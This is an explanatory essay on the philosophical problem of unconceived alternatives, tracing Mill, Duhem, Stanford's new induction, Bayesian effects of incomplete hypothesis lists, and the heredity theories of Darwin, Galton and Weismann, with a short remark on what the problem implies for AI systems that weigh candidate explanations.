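# The problem of unconceived alternatives: theories scientists failed to consider, and what this means for AI world models

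## The question and the ideas it rests on

The problem of unconceived alternatives, in the philosophy of science, concerns theories that nobody has thought of. Scientists often accept a theory because it accounts for the evidence better than every rival they have considered. That gives them good reason to think the theory true only if the true theory was among those they considered, and the comparison doesn't show that it was. The philosopher Kyle Stanford named the problem and gave it its present form in the 2000s. He argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the serious rivals that later displaced their theories.

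Philosophers call this way of reasoning eliminative inference. The reasoner lists the possible explanations of something, rules out all but one or ranks one above the rest, and accepts that one. When a lamp will not light, the owner tries a new bulb, then another socket, and concludes that the switch has failed. The conclusion is fairly safe because people built the lamp and only so many parts of it can fail. Scientists have no comparable list of the possible explanations of light or heredity. An unconceived alternative here means a rival theory that the evidence of the day supported well but that nobody at the time had thought of. Possibilities that the evidence gives no reason to take seriously do not count.

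The method is attractive because, if the list of possible answers is complete, ruling out every wrong one proves the right one. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), a talk abstract, describes the familiar worry that this only moves the difficulty to drawing up the list, and that alternatives nobody could have foreseen have undone influential arguments of this kind.

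How much this matters depends on what we want from a theory. Scientific realism is the view that the central claims of our best theories, including those about things nobody can observe, are probably and approximately true. Instrumentalism is the view that we should rely on theories as tools for prediction and action, without believing their claims about the unobservable. Tulodziecki explains in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that realists and their opponents both hold that the world exists independently of our minds, and both read theories literally, so that a claim about Higgs bosons really is about Higgs bosons. They disagree about whether a theory's success justifies believing such a claim.

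An unconceived alternative mainly threatens the realist. If nobody has thought of the true theory, the accepted theory may still fit everything observed so far, and an instrumentalist can go on using it. But the instrumentalist still faces some risk, because the true theory may make different predictions for cases that nobody has tested yet.

### Mill, Duhem and the nature of light

The worry is much older than Stanford's work. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, quotes John Stuart Mill's warning in *A System of Logic* that a hypothesis is not probably true just because it accounts for all the known phenomena. Mill wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for the phenomena about equally well, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles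 them.

Mill was thinking of the wave theory of light, which in his day described light as vibrations in an elastic fluid, the ether. Its supporters pointed out that it had predicted effects which experimenters later confirmed. Mill replied that if the laws of light partly match those of an elastic fluid, we should expect a few further matches whether or not the fluid exists. He saw no way to rule out a third hypothesis that would one day surpass the wave theory by as much as the wave theory had surpassed Newton's.

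The French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem made this point using the same example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1976), a reprinted chapter of a book from 1906. He argued that an experiment cannot imitate the geometer's proof by contradiction, making one hypothesis certain by listing every hypothesis that could explain a group of phenomena and refuting all the others. His main example was Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in water and in air. In Newton's theory, light consists of tiny projectiles, and how much it bends on entering a medium depends on the ratio of its speeds on the two sides, which implies that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implies the opposite. François Arago had proposed measuring the difference, and Foucault did so with a turning mirror that produced two spots of light, one colourless and one greenish. The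 greenish spot fell to the right, which meant that light was slower in water.

Does it follow that light is a wave? Duhem argued, to begin with, that Foucault had not even refuted particles. The prediction came from Newton's optics as a whole, including assumptions about the forces acting on the projectiles inside a medium, and the fault might lie there. (Strictly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out, Foucault saw only a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one, and it takes further theory to get from there to anything about speeds.)

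Duhem then granted, for the sake of argument, that the experiment does refute the particle theory. It would follow that light is waves in an ether only if light had to be one or the other, just as one of two contradictory theorems must be true. But James Clerk Maxwell had shown that light might just as well be a periodic electrical disturbance passing through an insulating medium, which was neither of Arago's two options. Duhem concluded that the physicist "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions".

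The example supports Arago slightly more than Duhem allowed. Light is still a wave in Maxwell's theory, which cast doubt on the earlier account of what is waving. Realists have built a reply on cases like this one, where the old theory got something right. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) offers a more direct answer to Duhem, arguing that philosophers have asked too much of such experiments. On its account, a crucial experiment tests two or more rival theories and, if it succeeds, confirms one and refutes the others, but it need not be decisive. That seems a fair description of what Foucault achieved. However, an experiment of this kind ranks only the theories already under consideration and leaves open whether scientists had considered enough of them.

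### Two kinds of underdetermination

Duhem's objections raise two different problems, which philosophers have often treated as one under the name "underdetermination." The term means that the available evidence is not enough to settle what we should believe.

Holist underdetermination concerns which belief to give up after a failed prediction. A theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these beliefs is wrong but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by postulating another planet,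 Vulcan, but no such planet existed, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

Contrastive underdetermination arises when a body of evidence supports more than one theory. Only this kind of underdetermination matters for unconceived alternatives. A scientist who knew which belief to blame for every failed prediction still wouldn't know whether a theory she has never thought of fits the evidence as well as her own. W. V. O. Quine, who did much to spread both kinds of underdetermination as ideas in the 20th century, treated them as one because he thought all our beliefs form a single web. On his view, each way of repairing the web counts as a rival theory. But the contrastive problem remains even if we reject that view.

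### Rivals that no evidence could tell apart

Much of the writing on contrastive underdetermination is about empirical equivalents. An empirical equivalent is a rival theory that contradicts the accepted one but makes exactly the same predictions about everything observable, so no evidence could favour either. The usual argument, as Tulodziecki lays it out, assumes that every theory has empirical equivalents and that fit with the observations is the only thing that counts towards believing a theory. If both assumptions are true, the evidence never singles out one theory.

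Empirically equivalent theories are hard to find. Bas van Fraassen's well-known example adds to Newton's physics either the claim that the universe as a whole is at rest or the claim that it is moving at some constant velocity. Nobody inside the universe could detect the difference. Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only at theories whose claims about observable things are all true, and equivalent theories don't threaten that aim. André Kukla offered recipes for constructing an equivalent to any theory. One produces the claim that the theory's observable consequences are true but the theory is false. Another produces the claim that the world obeys the theory whenever somebody is looking and behaves differently the rest of the time.

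Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that such constructions change the subject. Kukla's recipes are versions of Descartes' evil demon, who feeds us false experiences. They threaten our belief in rocks and trees as much as our belief in electrons, so they reveal no special weakness in science. Van Fraassen's variants add to Newton's physics a claim about absolute velocity for which that physics allows no evidence. A sensible Newtonian can leave the claim out, and if one of the variants were true, most of what she believed would still be true. A few better examples exist. John Earman pointed to a version of Newtonian theory that replaces the gravitational field with curved spacetime, and to models in general relativity with different global shapes that no observer could distinguish. Both come from one highly mathematical area of physics, and most philosophers of science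 have declined to generalise from them.

An unconceived alternative only has to be about as well supported by today's evidence as the accepted theory is. It may make quite different predictions, and later evidence may decide between the two, as it eventually did between particles and waves. The philosopher Larry Sklar called this predicament transient underdetermination. It would be harmless if it happened only once, but Stanford claims that whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably another serious rival that they have not thought of.

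Philip Kitcher had answered the older argument, that every theory has an equivalent, by asking its defenders to produce an actual rival for scientists to assess. That demand is reasonable there, but nobody can meet it for unconceived theories, because producing one would mean conceiving it. The realist may still ask for evidence that the missing theories exist, since their bare possibility is a poor reason to give up a theory that has done well. The missing theories can't supply that evidence themselves, so the obvious place to look is the record of what happened to earlier theories.

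### Laudan's pessimistic induction

Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied with a list of a dozen theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as we now know, refer to nothing. The list includes phlogiston, the caloric theory of heat, the humours of ancient medicine and the ether that was supposed to carry light. The ether is the hardest example for a realist to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory made the surprising and correct prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Laudan used the list to argue that success is not a reliable sign of truth. The broader argument,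 now called the pessimistic induction, is that since so many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, today's successful theories are probably false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* presents this as the main challenge that history poses to realism. The argument's strength depends on which theories are counted, and crystalline spheres make a weaker case than Fresnel's optics. Kyle Stanford's "new induction" draws on the same history but counts the occasions on which scientists failed to think of a serious rival theory.

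### Bayes' rule and the length of the list

Scientists seldom eliminate a theory outright. More often the evidence makes one theory less likely and another more so, which is why *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper on Stanford's argument, models eliminative inference with probabilities spread over the available theories. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which needs three terms. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before one takes a piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

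P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

or, in words, likelihood times prior, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. To get that last number one multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis on the list and adds up the results.

In an example based on Foucault's experiment, with invented numbers, a physicist gives the particle theory of light a prior of 0.6 and the theory of waves in an ether a prior of 0.4. She puts the likelihood of light being slower in water at 0.02 on the particle theory (not zero, because Duhem was right that someone might revise Newton's optics to fit the result) and at 0.9 on the ether theory. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.012 and 0.36, which add up to 0.372. Dividing each product by that sum gives the particle theory a probability of about 3% and the ether theory about 97%.

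Now suppose she thinks of Maxwell's theory before she does the calculation. She gives it a prior of 0.2, reduces the priors of the other two theories in proportion, and notes that it predicts Foucault's result as well as the ether theory does.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior, two listed | Posterior | Prior, three listed | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3% | 0.48 | 2% |
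| Waves in an ether | 0.90 | 0.40 | 97% | 0.32 | 60% |
| Electrical disturbance | 0.90 | not listed | none | 0.20 | 38% |

The probability of the ether theory has fallen from 97% to 60%, although the evidence is the same. The ether theory is still 30 times as probable as the particle theory, because the ratio between two listed theories does not depend on what else is on the list. Their absolute probabilities do depend on it, because dividing by the sum makes the posteriors of the listed hypotheses add up to one, whether or not the truth is among them. So the 97% was only the probability of the ether theory on the assumption that one of the two theories was true. Some Bayesians drop that assumption by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", though it is hard to say how much.

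The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that generate candidate explanations and weigh them by probability. One example is Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system can give weight only to the explanations it generates, so it may assign a high probability to an action being safe simply because it never generated the explanation on which the action is dangerous.

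## Stanford's argument that scientists miss serious rivals

The example of light shows that an incomplete list of theories can make a physicist far too confident. In practice this matters only if scientists' lists tend to leave out something important, and Sklar thought they did. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, credits his 1975 paper with raising the problem that Stanford later revived. According to *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (Muntean, 2022), Sklar claimed that every theory has incompatible alternatives, and that neither present evidence nor considerations such as plausibility and simplicity give us a rational way to choose among them. In his 1981 paper "Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?", he wrote of "vast numbers of perfectly respectable scientific hypotheses" that we haven't yet thought of.

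Stanford complained that Sklar had assumed, without argument, that serious unconceived rivals exist. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, points out that this complaint commits Stanford to starting as an agnostic about whether such rivals exist and then finding evidence that they do, since he holds that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason to stop believing a theory. Stanford first made the case that they exist in his 2001 paper and developed it in a book, *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

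### The new induction

In its strongest form, Stanford's argument runs as follows.

1. Scientists working on fundamental theories have repeatedly failed to conceive of rivals that their own evidence supported about as well as it supported the theory they accepted.
2. Later scientific communities accepted those rivals, so the rivals were serious theories and not philosophers' inventions.
3. Present theorists are not relevantly better than past ones at thinking of such rivals.
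4. So our present fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived.

To reach a conclusion about what we should believe, Stanford adds that eliminative inference is reliable only when we can be reasonably sure that we considered all the likely or plausible alternatives before ruling out all but one. We can't be sure of that if our fundamental theories probably have serious unconceived rivals. Van Fraassen had already warned that the best explanation we can think of might be the best of a bad lot. But he offered this only as a possibility, as Magnus (2009) notes in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, whereas Stanford offers evidence that it has happened.

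The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the pattern with mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes', then to Newton's, and then to today's. Stanford claims that the evidence available while each earlier theory was dominant also gave compelling support to the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* gives a simpler example. General relativity can explain all the data that Newton had, but nobody thought of it until the 20th century. Most of the detailed evidence in Stanford's book comes from 19th-century theories of heredity.

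Stanford concedes that today's theories are much better confirmed than any rival anyone has produced, so a realist can't answer him by showing how badly the known rivals do.

### What the premises need

For the historical premise to be true, scientists must have failed to think of the later theory. If they had considered and rejected it, their mistake would have been in comparing the theories. The evidence available at the time must also have supported the later theory about as well as the accepted one. This is hard to judge because the auxiliary assumptions behind a theory's predictions change too. Muntean reports Stanford's answer, which is that the old evidence typically supports the later theory, combined with the auxiliary assumptions scientists later adopted, as well as it supports the old theory with the old assumptions.

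That may let in too many rivals. Magnus considers special relativity in 1785. Classical mechanics and special relativity have different rules for converting one observer's measurements into those of another observer moving at speed v. The size of the disagreement depends on the quantity

1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. When this quantity is very close to 1, the two sets of rules give nearly the same results at everyday distances. For something moving at 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, v/c is one ten-thousandth and the quantity exceeds 1 by about five parts in a billion. Everything physicists had observed by 1785 moved slowly enough for the difference to be negligible, so both theories fitted.

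Magnus denies that this made them equally well confirmed. By the standards of the time, he argues, the relativistic rules would have been a mere sceptical fantasy. Bayes' rule helps to make his point precise. Writing R for relativity, N for Newton's mechanics and E for the evidence, we have

P(R | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | R) / P(E | N)] × [P(R) / P(N)]

If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the evidence doesn't change their relative probability. A physicist who initially thought relativity a thousand times less probable than Newton's mechanics should still think so afterwards. So a serious rival needs a reasonably high prior as well as a good fit with the evidence.

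Stanford argues that if an actual scientific community eventually accepts a theory, the theory was a serious possibility all along. Magnus replies that what counts as serious depends on what people know. If we unplugged ourselves from a computer simulation and started living in the world outside it, we would come to believe we had been living in a simulation. It doesn't follow that the simulation hypothesis is a serious rival to our physics today.

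Magnus seems to be right that a theory's later acceptance doesn't settle whether earlier scientists should have taken it seriously. Stanford's best cases are those where a contemporary would have found the missing idea plausible on first hearing it. Relativity in 1785 is a poor example. Among the heredity cases, Darwin's failure to consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other through a common cause looks like a better one.

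The third premise requires present theorists to resemble past ones only in their ability to think of the serious possibilities. They may be much better at testing theories. Stanford suggests that failing to think of alternatives might be a general weakness of human cognition, in which case better instruments would not fix it. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that science as a whole need not share an individual's blind spots, especially now that scientific communities are so much larger. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford (2006) attributes the failures to scientific communities as well as to individual scientists, but that is a further historical claim that needs its own evidence.

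### What a record of discarded theories can show

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Ruhmkorff argues that the sample is biased. If scientists are good at ranking theories but bad at thinking them up, then when they discard a theory, its replacement will usually be one that nobody had conceived when they accepted the old one. A historian who studies discarded theories will therefore keep finding unconceived alternatives, even if many other theories never needed replacing.

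Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists have accepted 100 fundamental theories, discarded 30 of them in favour of previously unconceived rivals, and kept 70. The rate of missed rivals is 100% among the discarded theories and at least 30% among all the theories. How much higher the overall rate is depends on how many of the 70 also have rivals that scientists missed. Stanford can't show that any of them do, because he can't produce the missing rivals, and a realist who counts them as having none is assuming the point in dispute. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to say for certain that a place has none.

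Stanford could reply that he didn't go looking for discarded theories. He chose biology because he expected missed rivals to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics, and he chose a fairly recent period whose scientists shared many of today's basic assumptions. Some of the theories he examined could have been ones we still accept, but none were. Ruhmkorff answers that the evidence would then be how often accepted theories turn out to be false, which is the old pessimistic induction.

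This is a strong objection to the word "probably" in Stanford's conclusion, but it doesn't refute a weaker claim, which Ruhmkorff's own account of the record supports. If one of our fundamental theories is badly wrong, comparing it with the rivals we already know about will probably not reveal the mistake. Anyone who relies on such comparisons has reason to worry, even without knowing how many of our theories are wrong.

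### Why later evidence does not end the problem

Stanford calls the predicament recurrent transient underdetermination. Suppose scientists accept theory A, but their evidence supports theory B about as well, and nobody has thought of B. Eventually somebody does. Experimenters find cases where A and B make different predictions, the results favour B, and scientists rightly switch. But all their evidence, old and new, also supports theory C, which nobody has thought of yet. They have good reason to prefer B to A, but still no good reason to think B is true. When somebody thinks of C, the process repeats.

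Waiting for more evidence doesn't answer Stanford's argument, even though evidence eventually decides between A and B, and later between B and C. Brigandt (2007), reviewing the book, stresses that scientists' inability to conceive of any particular alternative is temporary, and that Stanford's point is that this inability recurs. Scientists have to decide whether to believe B with the evidence they have at the time, and a future experiment that will decide between B and C gives them no reason to believe B now. Experimenters can also hardly set out to test B against C before anybody has thought of C.

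Ruhmkorff separates the claim that our best fundamental theories probably have serious unconceived rivals now from the stronger claim that they always will, however many rivals scientists discover. Stanford sometimes seems to hold the stronger claim, as when he describes the space of serious possibilities as apparently "indeterminate and unbounded". But doubt about today's theories requires only the weaker one. If the rivals ran out some day, scientists could in principle be justified in believing whatever theory was left, though they would need some way of telling that the rivals had run out.

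### Theorists rather than theories

Realists can reply to Laudan that present theories predict more, and more precisely, than the ones on his list, so the failure of the caloric theory is little evidence against them. Stanford grants for the sake of argument that present theories might differ from past ones in this way. But his own induction is about the people who think up theories, and a theory's success does not show that the scientists behind it searched more widely for alternatives than their predecessors did. Konstantinou (2022) writes in a seminar handout, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, that our theories may be in a better position than their predecessors while our theorists are no better at exhausting the alternatives.

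Magnus sees another advantage in counting scientists. A definite number of scientists worked between 1800 and 1850, even if historians would struggle to establish it. It is much less clear that those scientists considered a definite number of theories, because that depends on when two versions count as one theory and how much attention counts as considering it.

But the realist's reply still partly applies to the new induction. A serious rival has to account for everything the accepted theory gets right, which is harder the more precise those successes are. So a theory's success is some evidence about how many rivals remain, even if it is no evidence about the theorists' skill. It is far from conclusive, since Newton's mechanics was extremely successful and a very different theory reproduced its successes. A realist who relies on success would have to explain why the success of current theories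 leaves less room for a rival than the success of Newton's did.

The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues that the new induction is a red herring that poses no new problem for realism. For instance, if the parts of old theories responsible for their success survive in new ones, an unconceived successor looks less threatening. Magnus sees more value in the argument, because unconceived alternatives help to explain why science has gone wrong, whereas the pessimistic induction shows only that it has.

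### How far the doubt extends

Stanford accepts eliminative inference where the possibilities are few and known, as with the lamp that will not light, but objects to it where we have good reason to doubt that the list is complete. He has in mind theories about the constitution of matter, the remote history of the Earth, the smallest workings of our bodies and the farthest reaches of the universe, which he calls "fundamental" in a broad sense.

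Konstantinou gives three examples of conclusions the argument threatens: that nothing can travel faster than light, that spiders and humans share a common ancestor, and that life began when self-replicating molecules emerged from a chemical soup. If the argument does threaten all three, it seems to threaten some much more than others. Many independent kinds of evidence support common ancestry, while scientists are still largely choosing among proposals for how life began.

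Stanford also draws the limit of justified belief differently from van Fraassen. He allows that we may be justified in believing in some things we can't observe, and he thinks the limit depends on whether we can effectively consider the alternatives to a hypothesis. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) notes that Sherri Roush had independently identified the same challenge to realism, but that the two disagree considerably about its range.

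Whether Stanford's argument succeeds depends partly on how scientists support their theories. Stanford says they often, perhaps typically, use eliminative inference, which supports a theory by ruling out its rivals. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, point out that the argument leads to anti-realism only if inference to the best explanation is our central tool in remote areas of inquiry. They argue that biologists have long known this kind of inference is dangerous. If scientists can establish a cause by a method that doesn't depend on listing all its rivals, Stanford's argument doesn't apply to that result.

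Magnus finds Stanford inconsistent about the scope of his argument. In the 2001 version, Stanford did not specifically connect the argument to eliminative inference, and he concluded that we should not believe our best present theories. In the book, he proposes a "limited skepticism" that may have different force in different fields, but a few sentences later he describes a challenge to virtually all fundamental theories about remote domains of nature. Magnus thinks only the limited version is defensible, and that it has to be applied case by case.

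### Is this just scepticism?

Stanford had dismissed Kukla's constructions as a repeat of Descartes' demon, and critics have made the same complaint about his own argument. Magnus (2006), in *What's new about the new induction?*, argued that the new induction also merely restates familiar philosophical puzzles. The charge is too strong against the limited version of the argument, which Magnus himself later defended. No historical discovery could count against the demon, but Stanford's argument would fail if historians found that scientists had usually already thought of the theories that were later accepted. His argument also leaves many ordinary beliefs unchallenged. Since it is an induction from past experience, he can't be recommending that we give up induction.

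The defence works only if "serious" has a strict meaning. If it covers every hypothesis that people might some day accept, it covers the computer simulation hypothesis too, and the argument becomes general scepticism. A stricter standard avoids this but leaves Stanford with fewer historical cases. Konstantinou complains that terms like "plausible" and "good reason to doubt" are too vague to show how strict a standard Stanford intends.

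### Using a theory without believing it

Stanford recommends a form of instrumentalism on which, as Ruhmkorff describes it, we should not literally believe all the theories we accept. For example, engineers use general relativity to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. An instrumentalist about relativity can trust those corrections completely, and believe what the theory implies about clocks and satellites, without believing that spacetime is curved. The distinction makes sense because she can describe a clock without using relativity. She also has more reason to trust ordinary descriptions of objects than theories of particles. Some of those theories have turned out to be wrong, while our ordinary descriptions have, in Konstantinou's phrase, "never betrayed us in the past".

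Withholding belief from a theory is different from believing it false. If a theory has one incompatible rival that is equally probable, its own probability can't exceed one half, so we can't think it more likely true than false. It takes at least two such rivals, which limit its probability to one third, to make the theory probably false. A rival that is less probable than the theory limits its probability less.

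*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* attributes to Stanford the stronger conclusion that our best theories in fundamental domains are probably false, and denies that history supports it. But it holds that realists still have to provide evidence that there are probably no plausible unconceived alternatives, and that science may supply such evidence in the long run.

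## What the historical record shows: heredity and other cases

Stanford's main examples from heredity are the theories of Charles Darwin, his cousin Francis Galton and the German biologist August Weismann. Their published arguments and some of their letters survive, so we can check whether each man missed the later idea or considered and rejected it. Some of these cases support Stanford's historical premise much better than others.

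### Darwin's pangenesis

In *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication* (1868), Darwin proposed the "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis" as a single explanation for facts that seemed unconnected. A trait of a remote ancestor can suddenly reappear, and some animals regrow a lost limb at exactly the point of amputation. Darwin also believed that offspring inherit the effects of their parents' use or disuse of a body part. Domesticated ducks fly less and walk more than wild ones, and he thought their limb bones had changed to match because each generation inherited the effects.

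Darwin proposed that every cell throws off minute particles, which he called gemmules. They spread through the body, multiply by dividing, and collect in the eggs, sperm and buds. In the offspring, each gemmule that develops becomes a cell like the one it came from, so a duck's weakened wing produces gemmules for a weaker wing. He thought ancestral characters could return because some gemmules lie dormant for generations, and a salamander could regrow a lost leg because the rest of its body still held gemmules for it. Darwin admitted that the number of gemmules must be enormous, but he argued that this was no reason to reject the hypothesis, since naturalists had counted 4,872,000 eggs from a single cod.

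On this theory, the parent's body produces the child's body through gemmules. Novick and Scholl call such theories linear and contrast them with common-cause theories, which include modern genetics. On a common-cause theory, parent and child resemble each other because both bodies grew from shared hereditary material. Both kinds of theory explain ordinary family resemblance, but a linear theory implies that changes to a parent's body reach the child. A common-cause theory implies that they don't, just as a scratch on one photographic print has no effect on another print from the same negative.

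Darwin's failure to think of a common-cause theory is central to the case, and Stanford concludes that it offers impressive support for his argument. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that Darwin did not see such theories as serious contenders with equal explanatory power, even when Galton presented him with one. They also agree that Darwin was privately more confident in pangenesis than the word "provisional" suggests. In February 1868 he told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if pangenesis was now stillborn it would, "thank God, at some future time reappear".

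### Galton's rabbits

Galton liked pangenesis and set out to test it. If gemmules travel in the blood, a transfusion from one breed of rabbit should carry that breed's gemmules into another. He chose silver-grey rabbits, a pure breed whose young are normally silver-grey too, and gave them blood from other varieties before breeding them. If he had understood the theory correctly, some of the young should have looked like mongrels.

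The main practical problem was getting enough foreign blood into the rabbits. Galton removed the fibrin, the protein that makes blood clot, which let him put into one rabbit as much blood as he could get from two others of the same size. He later connected the circulations of two rabbits of different breeds for several minutes, and reported that this exchanged nearly half of their blood. The rabbits he treated this way included three silver-grey bucks and four silver-grey does.

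The young showed no trace of the other breeds. Galton reported the work to the Royal Society in March 1871 in *Experiments in pangenesis, by breeding from rabbits of a pure variety*. He then continued the experiments for two more generations with better apparatus and found "not the slightest sign" that the breed had become less pure.

Darwin replied in *Nature* that April, in a letter reprinted in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*. "I have not said one word about the blood," he wrote of his chapter on pangenesis. He had applied the hypothesis to plants and single-celled animals, which have no blood, so it could not depend on gemmules in the blood. He conceded that he had written of "the steady circulation of fluids throughout the body", but presumed he had been thinking of gemmules passing through the tissues from cell to cell. He admitted he had not thought hard enough about this when he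 first heard of the experiments.

Pearson thought Galton had been badly treated. Throughout the experiments, Galton had told Darwin what they were meant to show, and Darwin had suggested ways to modify and extend them. According to Pearson, Galton's letters are incompatible with Darwin ever having warned him that the blood was irrelevant.

Darwin's defence was still logically sound. The failed prediction depended on his theory together with other assumptions, a point Duhem would later make about theories of light, and Darwin gave up the assumption about how gemmules travel. But a common-cause theory would have predicted the rabbit result without any adjustment, and the result could not count in favour of such a theory until somebody proposed it.

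### What Darwin made of the alternative

Galton soon proposed one himself. He made a first attempt in *On Blood-relationship* in 1872, and in November 1875 he sent Darwin the proofs of a fuller paper. He explained in a letter that he regarded the parent's body as of very secondary importance in heredity, as a sample of the hereditary material rather than the material itself.

In a letter of 7 November 1875 (*To Francis Galton*), Darwin answered that he could "only here & there conjecture" where the two of them differed. He complained of undefined terms and could not work out where, on Galton's view, a male animal keeps the innumerable gemmules that go into its sperm over a lifetime. Galton began his reply the next day (*From Francis Galton*) with "Alas! alas!", because he had taken such pains to be clear.

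This exchange is good evidence for Stanford's reading. If Darwin had already considered and rejected a common-cause theory, he should have recognised one when his cousin Galton sent it to him. But Darwin also made substantive objections. He wrote that every year he attributed more to use and disuse, and that new cases had left him with "not a shadow of doubt" on another point, which the editors of his correspondence take to be the inheritance of injuries. He evidently understood that Galton's theory left little room for such effects, and thought he had evidence against it.

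The biologist George Romanes also testified that Darwin had the alternative in mind. In 1874 the two had long conversations about whether offspring inherit characters that a parent acquired during its life. Under Darwin's guidance, Romanes spent more than five years testing this in experiments, but they all failed and he never published them. He wrote in *An Examination of Weismannism* (1893) that the continuity of hereditary material from one generation to the next was "present to Darwin's mind as a logically possible alternative", and that Darwin wanted to exclude it by experiment.

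Romanes wrote nearly 20 years after those conversations, when Weismann had made the idea famous, and he wanted to show that English Darwinians had thought of it first. The conversations took place six years after Darwin published pangenesis, although Romanes believed an attentive reader could find the alternative in Darwin's original chapter. Someone could also doubt that children inherit a parent's acquired characteristics without having a theory of what parent and child share instead.

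The documents suggest that Darwin had no worked-out common-cause theory in 1868, even though he had been developing pangenesis since the 1840s. By the mid-1870s he had come across one, misunderstood part of it and rejected another part on the evidence. The case that he missed an alternative is therefore fairly good for 1868 but poor for 1875.

### Galton's stirp

*A Theory of Heredity*, the paper that had baffled Darwin, started from the fact that people pass on ancestral peculiarities they do not show themselves. Galton reasoned that everything a man inherited must have been in the fertilised egg, so the egg must have contained many more hereditary particles, or germs, than the ones that developed into his body. He called the whole collection the stirp, from the Latin for a root. In his theory, a small part of the stirp develops into the body. The rest, which he called the residue, stays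 latent, multiplies, and supplies the next generation's eggs and sperm.

Galton compared the stirp to a nation and the body to its parliament. In this analogy, a child's body is related to a parent's roughly as a colony's parliament is related to the mother country's. The two may be alike, but only because the colonists came from the same population.

The stirp theory explained several things that pangenesis explained badly or not at all. Brothers can differ a great deal although their stirps are nearly alike, just as a divided electorate may choose very different members at successive elections. The theory also explained the results of the rabbit experiments. Galton pointed out that if gemmules moved freely, they would pass between a mother and her unborn child until the child had very few of its father's left. People would then resemble their maternal grandmothers much more than their other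 grandparents, which is not what we observe.

Galton missed the idea that hereditary material can help build a body without being used up. In modern genetics, a parent can pass on copies of the same genes that built his own body. Galton thought instead that a germ became almost sterile once it developed into part of the body, so the traits a parent showed most strongly were the ones most likely to be missing from the residue. He used this to explain why the children of geniuses are often unremarkable, since the parent's own body had used up the few valuable germs. He gave a similar explanation for why gout skips a generation. On his account, nearly all the gout germs develop in the grandfather, leaving too few to affect his son, but these multiply unseen in the son until there are enough to affect the grandson.

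Galton came close to this question. He asked whether a germ might become more fertile by developing into a cell, and he argued that the evidence pointed the other way. But he never discussed a germ that directs the building of a cell and survives intact, and his argument works only if no such germ exists. This is better evidence of a missed idea than Darwin's puzzled letter, because the gap is in the reasoning itself. The gap may have mattered less, though, since Galton already had the main point that the body is not the source of what it passes on.

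### Weismann's germ-plasm

Galton had allowed that a few germs from the body's cells might reach the eggs and sperm, so acquired characters could be "faintly heritable". In the 1880s Weismann ruled out any such inheritance. Romanes describes the theory as starting from single-celled organisms, which reproduce by dividing, so their living matter need never die. In multicellular animals and plants, only the reproductive cells keep this potential immortality. They contain what Weismann called germ-plasm, which continues from generation to generation while each body that grows from it dies.

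A man born with a malformed finger may well have children with the same malformation, but a man who damages his finger in an accident almost certainly won't pass on the damage. Weismann's theory explained this difference by holding that nothing travels from the finger to the germ-plasm, so the accident cannot affect the children.

Weismann reached this theory by choosing between two possibilities. Either a germ cell uses up all of its contents in building the body, which must then make new germ cells from scratch, or some of the contents remain unchanged and pass into the germ cells of the next generation. He chose the second. To explain how one egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin, he proposed that dividing cells share out the hereditary material unequally. In his account, a line of cells that leads to muscle loses the units for everything else until only the units for muscle remain,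 while the germ line keeps the full set.

Biologists now think that nearly every cell in the body has the full set of genes, and that cells become different by using different genes. Weismann's two possibilities did not include this, because in both of them building a body uses up hereditary material. So this looks like a clear example of choosing from an incomplete list.

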